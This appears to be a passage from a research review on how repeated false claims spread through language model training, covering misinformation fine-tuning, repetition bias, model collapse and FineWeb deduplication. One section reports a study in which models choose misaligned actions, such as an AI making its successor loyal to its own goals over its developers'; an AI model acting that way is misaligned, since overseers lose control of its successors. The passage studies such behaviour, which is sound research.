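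Part of this gap comes from the game's design, since the program can correct for any one wrong answer. But the gap also appears in the model's individual answers, before any correction. On single questions that separated the true capital from the false one, the smallest model favoured the false side 42.4% of the time after false training, compared with 27–29% after truthful training. This is a clear effect, but 42.4% is far below the 100% in the direct test.

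The direct test could also miss an effect. In a version with 500 false statements per country, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Yet those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which a choice changed from the correct answer to the false one. The training had nearly eliminated the model's preference for the truth without reversing it, and a test that records only the preferred answer cannot detect that.

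Tian and Rizoiu also used real misinformation. In January 2020, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's bushfires. The police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 of them over fires they had allegedly lit deliberately. The posts left out this distinction, much as later authors left out a qualification in the opioid letter.

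After training on text that included 100 passages from the posts, a Qwen3.5 model produced claims of arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires. The count was 3 of 36 after training on corrected passages and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Most of the questions did not mention arson. Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, and others gave 133, 18 or 13, so a search for "183" would have missed more than half of the false answers.

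A further experiment tested the number and the wording separately. Passages that said "arrests for arson" led to the false claim in 58.3% of answers even when they gave the correct number, 24, while passages that gave 183 but described the charges accurately never led to it. The study was small and covered only one claim, and its results varied considerably between training runs, but it suggests that checking figures is a poor way to find a woozle when the main error is in how the figures are described.

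Correcting the models afterwards helped less than their direct answers suggested. In one experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained models on false statements about capitals in place of the true ones, then trained them on the truth. The corrected models preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from random choice. Models given the same correction without the earlier false training won 88.4%. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, the corrected models still won 82.7%. Such a severe failure may therefore be uncommon, but developers would not notice it by asking a model for the capital.

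### Repetition in the prompt

A chatbot that searches the web may find pages that contradict one another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how models choose between conflicting claims. They used facts about invented people, places and products so that the models could not already know the answers. They made pairs of tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, then showed a model both tables with a multiple-choice question about that detail and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They repeated every question with the tables in the opposite order, because models often favour information based on its position.

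The researchers then named an invented source above each table and measured how far the probabilities moved. If a model gave an answer a 50% probability without sources and 60% with them, the sources had shifted its preference by 10 percentage points. The 13 openly available models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, had similar preferences. Eleven favoured both government agencies and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

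To test repetition, the researchers paired a table from a government agency with a conflicting one from social media. They varied how often the social media table appeared and how many users' names it carried, and compared each result with that for a single appearance under one user's name.

| Social media users named | Copies of their table | Average shift from one user and one copy |
|---|---|---|
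| 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |
| 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |

A second copy therefore shifted the models' preference by about 28–30 points, while a second name shifted it by only about 4–6. All 13 models preferred the social media version when its text appeared twice, but kept to the government's when the text appeared once under two names. This tendency to favour a claim because its text appears more often, regardless of who said it, is called repetition bias. A second copy from the same user adds no evidence, but a second user might add a little, so a 6-point shift for a second name is not obviously too small.

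Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the bias but usually didn't remove it. The researchers had more success with fine-tuning, a short period of further training. They trained a copy of Google's Gemma-3-4B so that, when a table was repeated, it gave the same answers the original model had given without the repetition. Combined with a prompt to consider the sources, this training reduced the effect of repetition by 79.2% when a government source conflicted with an unnamed one. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source.

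That remedy is only partial. The researchers tested it on one small model, and the repeated tables were identical, so a program could have deleted the extra copies. On the web, copies differ in wording, and some pages that agree are independent. The fine-tuned model also differed less in how it responded to two users with separate tables and two users sharing one. That is right only if the second table adds no information. If the users had checked the fact separately, ignoring the second table would be the excessive discounting that Shao and colleagues observed.

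In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) used short news reports instead of tables. They showed four models one or more reports from invented outlets, then asked the models whether 80 false claims about invented people were true.

| Model | One report | Three identical reports | Three reworded reports | Three identical reports, with a note that they are one wire story |
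|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 100% | 0% |

The models had no other information about these people and accepted true claims at nearly the same rates, so accepting a false claim here is not in itself a mistake. The problem is the rise in acceptance caused by copies, which was large for the two smaller models but not statistically significant for the two Gemini models. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded strongly to a label that identified the common source. But when the reports were worded differently, it still accepted 36% of the claims despite a note that the reports were rewrites of one story.

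Acceptance did not rise steadily with the number of copies. With ten identical reports, it fell back to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. The outlets' names also mattered. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Schuster and colleagues, by contrast, found that repeating one source's table was enough to sway every model. Their models had to choose between two conflicting tables, whereas Metales and colleagues let a model reject a claim outright.

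Shao and colleagues found that newer models can follow an explicit rule about copies, but a search that returns one story from several Pravda sites comes with no such rule. Software can instead remove the copies before the model reads them. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real news articles and used software to pass on only one report from each group of suspected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted fell from 57–67% to 9% for plain copies, 14% for rewordings, and 34% for rewordings with invented details. The share of true claims it accepted also fell, by 2.4 percentage points. The software cannot help when outlets agree on a falsehood and each write their own version.

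### The illusory truth effect in models

Lynn Hasher and colleagues first demonstrated the illusory truth effect in 1977, with students who rated the truth of 60 statements in three sessions two weeks apart. Repetition raised the ratings of true and false statements alike. Psychologists usually explain this by fluency, meaning that a familiar statement is easier to process and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Later experiments found the effect even for statements that contradicted what participants knew.

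A language model could show the same pattern for different reasons. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (September 2026), Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák had four models play a social media user who scrolls through five feeds of four posts each. One statement appeared in every feed. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones for truth on a scale from 1 to 7. In separate runs, it rated importance, interest or sentiment, so the researchers could tell whether repetition affected truth ratings in particular.

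| Model | Change in truth rating after repetition | Change in importance rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +0.98 | +0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.01 | +1.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.10 | −0.15 |
| GPT-5-nano | No significant change | No significant change |

Only Gemma came close to the human pattern: repetition clearly raised its ratings, and raised them most for truth. Qwen rated repeated statements higher in every respect, which looks more like a general response to familiarity. GPT-5-nano rated repeated statements slightly less interesting and no truer. All four models are small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current ones. The other posts in the feeds accounted for about a quarter of the variation in ratings, as much as the statements themselves did.

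Llama-3.1-8B was also among the models that Schuster and colleagues tested. It barely changed its ratings after five repetitions of a post, yet a single repeated table was enough to change which source it followed. Because a model can be resistant to repetition in one task and susceptible in another, it makes little sense to say that it has or lacks the illusory truth effect in general.

### Learning to discount a source

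Training might teach a model to give less weight to later statements from sources that have repeatedly been wrong. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found a modest effect of this kind in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on statements linking invented names to famous people, along with questions and answers about those names. They marked each statement with one of two random strings of characters, depending on whether it agreed with the answers.

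The researchers then trained the model on new statements with the same two markers and no answers to check them against. The model used the new statements more if they carried the marker that had been reliable before, a small but statistically significant difference. However, when asked directly whom an invented name stood for, the model did even better on statements with a marker that was new to it, which the researchers could not explain.

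*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) examines a related problem: how useless text affects the learning of useful text. The study trained models on invented biographies. One eighth of the text was useful, describing people whose details each appeared 100 times during training. The rest was "junk" about a huge number of other people, most of whom appeared no more than once. The junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of about 20. Adding a special marker to the start of every useful document cut that reduction to a factor of about two, even though the training included no explanation of the marker.

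Allen-Zhu and Li compare the marker to a domain name such as wikipedia.org and suggest that developers add one to every document. Because their junk data was irrelevant rather than false, the models learned which documents were worth storing, but the experiments didn't test how they handle conflicting claims about one person. When the junk consisted of the same 1,000 biographies repeated many times, it did not harm the useful knowledge. Heavy repetition of one claim may therefore do little to harm what a model learns about other subjects.

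Researchers have since tried source labels on real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with each page's full web address reached the same average test score after 60 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 100 billion. Labels for quality and topic made no noticeable difference in that study, but *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that they also sped up training if they were detailed enough. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found, however, that labels made models less accurate at inferring the hidden structure of a text from a short prompt.

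A model could learn faster from labelled documents without learning which sources are reliable. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) considers whether models learn source reliability, but also the simpler explanation that labels help by grouping similar documents. In its experiments, topic labels written by a model worked about as well as domain names, which fits the simpler explanation better. None of these four studies tested whether labelling a corpus makes a model less likely to assert a false claim that many pages repeat.

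A model that learned to favour reliable domains might still assert a woozle, because a domain name identifies who published a page but not where its claims came from. Respected publishers printed both the "Brazilian aardvark" and the misreading of the opioid letter, so training that gave these publishers more weight would also give more weight to those errors.

### Claims about AI

Unlike a wrong date, a false claim about AI systems may become true through repetition, because a model that learns how AI assistants supposedly behave could start to behave that way. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. They varied only the text about AI, either removing most of it or adding AI-written documents that made up about 1% of the total.

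They then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned, meaning it went against what the AI's developers or users would want. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal either to the developers' stated goals or to the AI's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in about two thirds of the scenarios.

| Training text | Misaligned choices, situations covered by the added documents | Misaligned choices, other situations |
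|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

More text about misaligned AI had little effect, and none on situations the documents did not cover, perhaps because ordinary web text already contains enough of it. Documents about well-behaved AI had a much larger effect. Some of that was close to practising the test, because the researchers wrote thousands of documents for each covered question in which an AI chose the better action and explained why. But the model chose the worse action just as rarely in situations the documents did not cover, so it had learned something more general than the test answers.

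The effect of removing text about AI is harder to interpret. The filter flagged 9.3% of the original pretraining data, and the researchers replaced the removed text by repeating other documents, so the two models' training data differed in more than the amount of text about AI. The researchers also trained only one model of each kind. And a choice between two written options does not show how a model would act in a long task with real tools.

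Developers normally train a model further before releasing it as an assistant, which could have erased these differences. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same additional training in following instructions and avoiding harmful answers. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, harmless and honest, the version trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time in the covered situations, compared with 9% for the version that had read about well-behaved AI. The version with added documents about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one, possibly because early exposure to bad behaviour made it easier to train away. But when the researchers added such documents only near the end of pretraining, misaligned choices increased, and the increase remained after the additional training.

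## Training models on the output of earlier models

In most of these experiments, researchers set how often a claim appeared. On the web, models can add to the repetition. A model includes a claim in an answer, a user publishes the answer, and a crawler collects the page for the next model's training data. This loop matters more as models write a growing share of new pages.

Most research on training models on earlier models' output concerns model collapse, the loss of rare content and variety when each generation trains on the output of the one before. Collapse affects the whole range of what a model can write, whereas a woozle is a single claim that looks better supported as it is repeated. Evidence about one therefore doesn't automatically apply to the other, and a remedy for collapse may not correct a woozle.

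### Rare content disappears first

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues distinguish two stages of collapse. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare content. In late collapse, its output barely resembles the original data and usually has much less variety.

They trace the process to three kinds of error. The main one is statistical and would affect even a perfect model, because any finite sample can miss something. Suppose a claim appears once in a million texts, and a model that has learned the exact frequencies writes a million new ones. The claim has about a 37% chance of not appearing in the new texts, compared with 0.7% for a claim that started with five copies. A later model that trains only on the new texts cannot recover what they left out. The second kind occurs when a model is too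 simple for its data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, for example, will predict many values in the gap between them. The third comes from flaws in the training procedure, which would remain even with unlimited data.

To test this on language models, Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia text. The model was given each block of 64 tokens and generated the next 64, and these continuations became the training text for the next generation. The researchers measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. Training on the real text had reduced it from 115 to 34. Training on generated text alone raised it by 20 to 28 points, but the increase was minor when each generation was also trained on a random 10% of the original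 text.

Over successive generations, the models produced more text to which the first model assigned a high probability, but also more text that the first model would almost never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, while the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours, including blue and red.

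The researchers generated this text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of choosing among them at random, and this could have reduced its variety. Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, used random sampling with the same model, and perplexity still rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations. Le's models also generated text without a human-written prompt, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable.

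### Adding text instead of replacing it

Shumailov and colleagues discarded all or most of the original text after the first generation, but the web keeps old pages when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping the old text makes a difference. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They then either replaced the previous training text with each model's output or added the output to all the earlier text.

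The error on held-out stories rose from one generation to the next when generated text replaced the old text, but stayed the same or fell when generated text was added to it. Models still got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old text with as much purely generated text as the accumulated set contained, so the larger amount of text does not explain the difference. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories collection, so the "real" data in this experiment was already the output of earlier models.

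Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved the result for a simple case in which each generation fits a linear formula to noisy data produced by the previous formula. If the first model's error is *E*, then

- with replacement, the error after *n* generations is *E* × *n*;
- with accumulation, it is *E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²), which never exceeds *E* × π²/6, or about 1.64*E*.

The tenth model's error is therefore 10*E* with replacement and 1.55*E* with accumulation. Accumulation limits the error because the tenth batch is only a tenth of the data, so its noise adds a hundredth as much squared error as it would with replacement. But as more models are trained, the error still approaches 1.64*E*, which is 64% above the first model's. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) similarly notes that in later research, accumulating a lot of synthetic data left the final model worse than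 one trained on real data alone.

Accumulating data also did not fully protect rare content. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated the experiment with a model that generates pictures of faces, the error still rose, although much more slowly than when new data replaced the old. The pictures kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose details such as glasses.

Much of the later dispute was about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, examined 28 papers and found eight definitions, including any increase in error, an unlimited increase, and the disappearance of rare data. In one case they describe, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The researchers who ran the experiment called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues disagreed, based on the same graph, because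 the error had stopped rising.

Different standards for collapse also explain much of a sharper disagreement. Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues argued that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share of the training data shrinks towards zero. That can be true if collapse means performing worse than a model trained only on real data, even though the error never grows without limit.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that a catastrophic decline is unlikely, because developers keep old data, add new data and improve their filters. They calculate that, in the simplest mathematical model, developers could train trillions of models on a web-sized corpus before total collapse became a concern. They do expect models to lose some rare content, but can't say how much or how quickly. Their paper is not fully independent support for Gerstgrasser and colleagues, since Rylan Schaeffer and Sanmi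 Koyejo co-wrote both papers. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (December 2025) still described the field as lacking a general definition of collapse.

Le's experiments, posted in November 2026, show more clearly how much human text is enough in a small system. Le trained very simple models, which predict each word mainly from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Rare words here are those outside the 1,000 most frequent.

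| Training text for each generation | Rare words kept after 12 generations | Perplexity compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| Model output only | 20% | 7.7 times |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 2.8 times |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 1.6 times |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 1.3 times |
| All earlier text kept | 100% | 1.3 times |

A calculation that assumes words are sampled at random predicted the rare-word figures in the first four rows almost exactly, without being adjusted to fit the results. Such simple models therefore lose rare words mostly because those words happen not to be sampled, and fresh text restores them. When OPT-125m trained only on model output, it kept more rare words than the calculation predicted, probably because every generation started from the same pretrained parameters.

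A model can also learn safely from another model if there is good data earlier in the training chain. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's output. In its mathematical framework, a model can train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if no chain of training data connects it to an unstable source.

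Developers can also select which generated text to keep, but the results depend on the selection rule. When Le kept the half of OPT-125m's output to which the model assigned the highest probability, only 5% of the rare words remained after ten generations, compared with 57% for a random half. Selecting by quality can work better. In *The Anti-Ouroboros Effect*, Adapala (2025) fine-tuned a 2-billion-parameter model on its own summaries of scientific papers, keeping only those that sufficiently resembled reference summaries. Adapala reports a 6.6% improvement, but measures it from a dip after the first round. The final score of 0.1746 equals the original model's, so the filter prevented the decline of about 4% seen without it but produced no net gain on that measure. The test used only 50 articles.

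By late 2026, the two sides disagreed less about the experiments than about how to describe them. Repeatedly replacing human text with model output seriously damages the models trained on it, and keeping or adding human text limits the damage. The experiments used small models and far less text than large commercial models are trained on, so it remains unknown how much rare knowledge the commercial models are losing.

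### Some kinds of text drift more than others

The damage also depends on the human text at the start of the loop. In *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) ran chains of 20 generations on Twitter and Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. In each generation, they fine-tuned a fresh model with 1 to 2 billion parameters on a sample from a growing pool of human and generated text, then added the model's output and new human text to the pool.

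On a large collection of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. They fell more as the synthetic share rose to about half, then changed little as it rose further. Both fell a good deal on one set of Reddit posts but only a little on another.

To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided the text into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each. Quality tended to fall more in clusters with a wider variety of words, and less in those with a wider variety of meanings or better writing to begin with. These are correlations, so they do not show that changing a text's vocabulary would change the result, but their direction was consistent wherever they were statistically significant.

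The researchers then trained models on all three kinds of text together. Of the 21 significant relationships they found, only three linked the properties of one kind of text to changes in another. A model's tweets could get worse while its encyclopedia paragraphs did not. An average over the whole web could therefore hide serious losses on some sites. However, these models were small and fine-tuned on only a few thousand posts at a time, and large models may keep subjects more or less separate than these did.

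### A claim can gain weight while quality holds

A measure of general quality can miss a woozle for a similar reason. A model may learn a false date that has become more common in the training text without losing any vocabulary, grammar or knowledge of other subjects. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect synthetic training data, cites earlier research in which the fluency and factual accuracy of recursively trained models diverged.

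Error and loss of variety are separate effects in the mathematics of model collapse. Shumailov and colleagues proved that if each generation fits a bell curve to samples from the previous one, the curve eventually narrows to a point while its expected distance from the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the distance grows because the curve's centre drifts, not because the curve narrows.

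Le tested what happens when individual claims go out of date. The training text described where 2,000 invented people lived, and in some runs 40% of them moved between model generations. New human text, 30% of the total, always gave the current city, but the models' own output often gave an old one. Models named an outdated city for 21% of the people when each generation continued training from the previous model's parameters, compared with 8% when each started from the original pretrained model and at most 3% when all the text was new.

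Such answers resemble a woozle in which the original source was correct but is now out of date. Le found no comparable effect with ordinary text. When models were trained on abstracts of computing papers, replacing the whole human-written collection with later abstracts at every generation barely changed their error on current text. A change of address makes an old sentence false, whereas new abstracts mostly introduce new words and subjects.

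### A toy model of two claims

This toy model, which uses invented numbers, shows how a claim can gain weight without new evidence. Suppose 60% of human texts on a subject state A and 40% state B, and these shares never change. Each new corpus is half new human text and half the output of a model trained on the previous corpus.

If the model reproduces the shares faithfully, 60% of its output states A. Half of 60% plus half of 60% is 60%, so the share stays the same in every generation.

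Now suppose the model sharpens the shares by squaring them and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. If *p* is the share of the corpus that states A, the share of the model's output that states A is

*p*² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²).

Squaring 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.36 and 0.16, so A makes up 0.36/0.52, or 69.2%, of the first model's output. Mixing that output with an equal amount of human text raises A to 64.6% of the next corpus. The next model sharpens that higher share, and so on.

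| Generation of the corpus | Faithful output, half human text | Sharpened output, half human text | Sharpened output, no new human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 60% | 64.6% | 69.2% |
| 2 | 60% | 68.5% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 71.2% | 96.2% |
| 4 | 60% | 73.0% | 99.8% |
| 10 | 60% | 75.0% | Over 99.9% |

If half the text is new human text, A levels off at 75% of the corpus, which is the average of 60% in the human text and 90% in the model's output. Without new human text, A rises to 100%.

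The calculation does not depend on whether A is true. A rises from 60% to 75% even if it is false, and if it is true, the same process suppresses the error. In this model, sharpened output drives the loop by increasing the lead of whichever claim starts ahead.

The change would barely affect the score on a test of general quality. For a model that has learned the 75% share, the average loss on human text rises from 0.67 to 0.73 for the word that separates A from B and stays the same for every other word in the test.

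Keeping old text in the pool, the main remedy for collapse, slows the rise in A's share but does not lower the level it approaches. If every corpus is kept and half of each addition is model output, A's share is 68% after ten additions instead of 75%, but it continues to rise towards 75%. The original texts make up a shrinking part of the pool, and A's share is slightly higher in each addition than in the pool.

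Sharpening is a normal part of text generation. Many systems have a temperature setting that controls how strongly they favour probable tokens. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses tokens in proportion to their probabilities. At 0.5, it first squares and rescales those probabilities, as in the toy model. A model that always chose the most likely claim would state A every time, raising A to 80% of the corpus.

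*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses a closely related case. In its example, photographs of female health workers do not show whether each woman is a doctor or a nurse, and two thirds of the existing labels are "nurse". A program that always picks the likelier label marks every woman as a nurse, and adding its labels to the next training set raises the share of nurses. The share stays at two thirds if the program instead picks labels in proportion to their frequency.

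They proved a limit on how far such a loop can drift from the human data. If each round adds *m* human examples and *k* model examples, and a model's output never differs from its training data by more than *δ*, the output stays within *δ* × (*m* + *k*)/*m* of the human data. In the toy model, *m* and *k* are equal and sharpening adds at most 15 percentage points in one step, so the limit is 30 points, which the model reaches by going from 60% to 90%. In their experiments with generated text, toxic language and repetition increased over time, and random sampling was considerably more stable than beam search.

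Real models do not always favour the majority. Kovač and colleagues trained chains of models on tweets by US senators, with the left-wing share set at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Strongly left-wing or right-wing collections became more moderate. Moderately left-wing ones moved further left, but moderately right-wing ones ended up leaning left. This is more consistent with a pull towards a position the models already favoured than with a simple advantage for the majority. What a model learned before the loop began can thus outweigh the balance of views in the new text.

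The toy model also assumes that human writers never change how they find things out, which is optimistic. Some will ask a language model and publish its answer, so their text is human-written but not an independent source. Le modelled this choice. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and the effort of investigating takes 0.3 off that value, so people who investigate end up with 0.7. Asking the model takes nothing off. While the model is right more than 70% of the time, asking is worth more on average, so fewer people investigate and the next model has less independent information. Accuracy falls until it reaches 70%, where asking and investigating are worth the same.

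The amount of independent information needed to hold that level depends on how the model answers. With 5% of facts changing between releases, 12% of the corpus must be independent if the model states claims in proportion to their frequency, but 32% if it always states the majority view. Accuracy is higher if people can check answers easily, because they correct errors before they publish. It settles at about 93% when the effort of checking is set to 0.05. Le tested these results only in simulations, and real people differ in what they know and how much they care about being right.

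### False statements that a model learns from itself

A model can also reinforce its own errors before anything reaches the web. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) studies training that follows pretraining and uses no newly scraped text. The model writes out its reasoning and then answers a question. Training rewards correct final answers by making the whole successful attempt more likely, including any false statements in the reasoning. In the paper's illustration, a model correctly names Mount Everest as the highest mountain after suggesting that it is in Arizona.

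Atmakuru and Goyal trained six open models, the largest with 30 billion parameters, on questions about general knowledge or a set of articles and short books. They collected false statements from attempts that had ended in a correct answer, turned each into a multiple-choice question, and tested whether later versions of the model would select the false statement. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false statement, depending on the model and the questions.

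| Test | Average result |
|---|---|
| Selecting false statements from rewarded attempts | Up 4.83 percentage points |
| Selecting false statements from questions not used in training | Up 0.17 points |
| Correctly choosing "None of the above" after a false statement was rewarded | Down 7.23 points |

On the general-knowledge questions, models learned false claims about equally well whether or not they had retracted them in their reasoning. The effect was stronger for harder questions, perhaps because the program gives a larger reward to a correct answer when most attempts fail. It also persisted through a second round of training.

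The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reward, because the model never practised the untrained questions at all. False statements from failed attempts at the trained questions would have made a closer comparison. Choosing a false option from a list is also easier than volunteering it, as Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge, though they found that the models became more likely to produce the rewarded statements when given the original question.

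This resembles a woozle, though not in the strict sense, since no one cites anything. A false statement gains weight from appearing beside a correct answer, even though the answer is no evidence for it. Someone searching the pretraining corpus for the statement's source might find nothing, because the only source could be an unpublished attempt that the model wrote during training.

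## What filters can and cannot see: one false claim in a web-text pipeline

A false statement on a web page reaches a web filter, unlike one that a model writes during its own training. The pipeline that turns pages into training text is therefore the first place where developers could stop a woozle. FineWeb, a corpus that the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, is a good pipeline to examine because its developers documented each step. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into 15 trillion tokens of English text.

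The main cleaning steps were much the same as for Olmo 3. They included simple rules, such as one that removed pages on which almost no line ended in punctuation. The developers chose these steps mostly by training small models on the resulting text and comparing their scores on tests of common sense and general knowledge. No step checked whether a statement was true, and a wrong date in local history would not have changed the scores.

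Take again the bridge that opened in 1894 and that a careless web page dates to 1890. Suppose one snapshot contains 153 pages that mention the opening:

- 100 verbatim copies of the careless page, including the original;
- 20 paraphrases of it by people;
- 30 paraphrases of it by language models;
- 3 independent reports that give 1894, whose writers used the town records, a newspaper of the time and the builder's accounts.

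The false date starts with a lead of 50 to 1, although it has one origin and the true date has three.

### Finding copies by their wording

FineWeb's developers removed near-duplicates with MinHash, a method that estimates how much two texts overlap without comparing them word by word. The program lists every sequence of five consecutive words on each page. The overlap *s* of two pages is the number of distinct sequences they share, divided by the number of distinct sequences that appear on either page. A hash function gives each sequence a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence, and the program keeps only the smallest number for each page. Every distinct sequence on the two pages is equally likely to have the smallest number, so the program keeps the same number for both pages with probability *s*.

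Penedo and colleagues repeated this with 112 hash functions and divided the results into 14 bands of 8. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. In any one band this happens with probability *s*⁸, so it fails to happen in all 14 with probability (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. The chance of a match is therefore

1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴,

or 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ for *b* bands of *r* hashes.

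| Overlap of the two pages | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| 85% | 98.8% |
| 80% | 92% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 70% | 56% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 30% | 0.1% |

Paraphrasing reduces the overlap quickly, because each changed word alters up to five of the five-word sequences. A 100-word text has 96 such sequences. Changing ten evenly spaced words and keeping the other 90 can alter 50 of them. The two versions then share 46 of 146 distinct sequences, an overlap of 32%, and MinHash would have only about a 1 in 700 chance of matching them.

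Using more hash functions would not help with paraphrases. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), which describes an earlier corpus, uses the same formula with 450 bands of 20 hashes. Those settings make the cut-off near 75% sharper, so even fewer texts with a low overlap match. Clustering helps a little, because if page A matches B and B matches C, FineWeb's program puts all three in one cluster, even when A and C have little in common. It then keeps one page at random, which may not be the original.

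In the bridge example, MinHash would remove all but one of the 100 verbatim copies but leave nearly all 50 paraphrases. The false date's lead would fall from 50:1 to 17:1.

MinHash also compares whole pages, while a woozle may be a single sentence. If two 500-word pages share only a 30-word sentence, their overlap is under 3%, and MinHash keeps both. *Olmo 3* describes a further step that removes repeated passages within pages, but only if they are at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words. Longer shared passages can also remain after deduplication. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a corpus of Polish text from before 1918, checked 2,944 deduplicated documents and found that about 6% were at least half contained in the rest of the corpus. MinHash could also miss two editions of one book if one was a clean transcription and the other a scan in old spelling.

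### Copies that developers put back

Even verbatim copies can survive in FineWeb, because Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates only within each snapshot. A page that the crawler fetched for all 96 snapshots may appear 96 times. They had first removed duplicates across all the snapshots, but models trained on the result improved very little. In a snapshot from 2013, the 10% of the text that survived was worse than the 90% they had removed, with more adverts and incoherent lists of keywords. Good pages probably tend to stay online, so the crawler fetches them repeatedly.

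Several newer pipelines compare snapshots with one another. Olmo 3 and *FLUX* (2026) removed duplicates across all the crawls they used. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, keeps FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 but compares each new month of text with everything collected before it.

Some developers then repeat documents on purpose, on the theory that people copy good pages more often. *K2-V2* (2025) calls duplication "only an indirect indicator of quality" but still weights documents by their number of duplicates. A document with 2 to 5 duplicates counts three times, one with up to 100 counts five times, and one with more than 1,000 counts ten times. The careless page about the bridge would therefore appear five times, and the false date's lead would grow from 51 pages against 3 to 55 against 3.

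*FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb to more than 1,000 languages, criticises these weights for favouring the most-copied documents, which its developers found to be generally worse. They looked at how many documents of each cluster size their other filters removed. In most languages, the filters removed more of the documents that appeared only once and more of the extremely common ones, so the developers repeated those in between, up to ten times. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a corpus of European Portuguese, similarly caps the weight of very large clusters because they are likely to be spam. These schemes are better at spotting boilerplate, but they give the most weight to moderately common text, which is likely to include a successful woozle.

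Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, took the idea further. They combined existing Arabic, Turkish and Hindi web corpora and kept the documents that appeared in at least two, treating each corpus as an "independent" vote on quality. In Arabic, models trained on these documents scored 4.5% better than models trained on the best single corpus. This is decent evidence that agreement between filters helps to find well-formed text. But Alrashed and Orabona also describe the filters as drawing on a shared pool of web content, and some of the votes overlap more directly. They count C4 and CulturaX separately, although CulturaX was built partly from the multilingual version of C4. If two corpora keep the same page about the bridge, that page is still only one source, and neither group has checked its claim against the town records.

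### Matching by meaning

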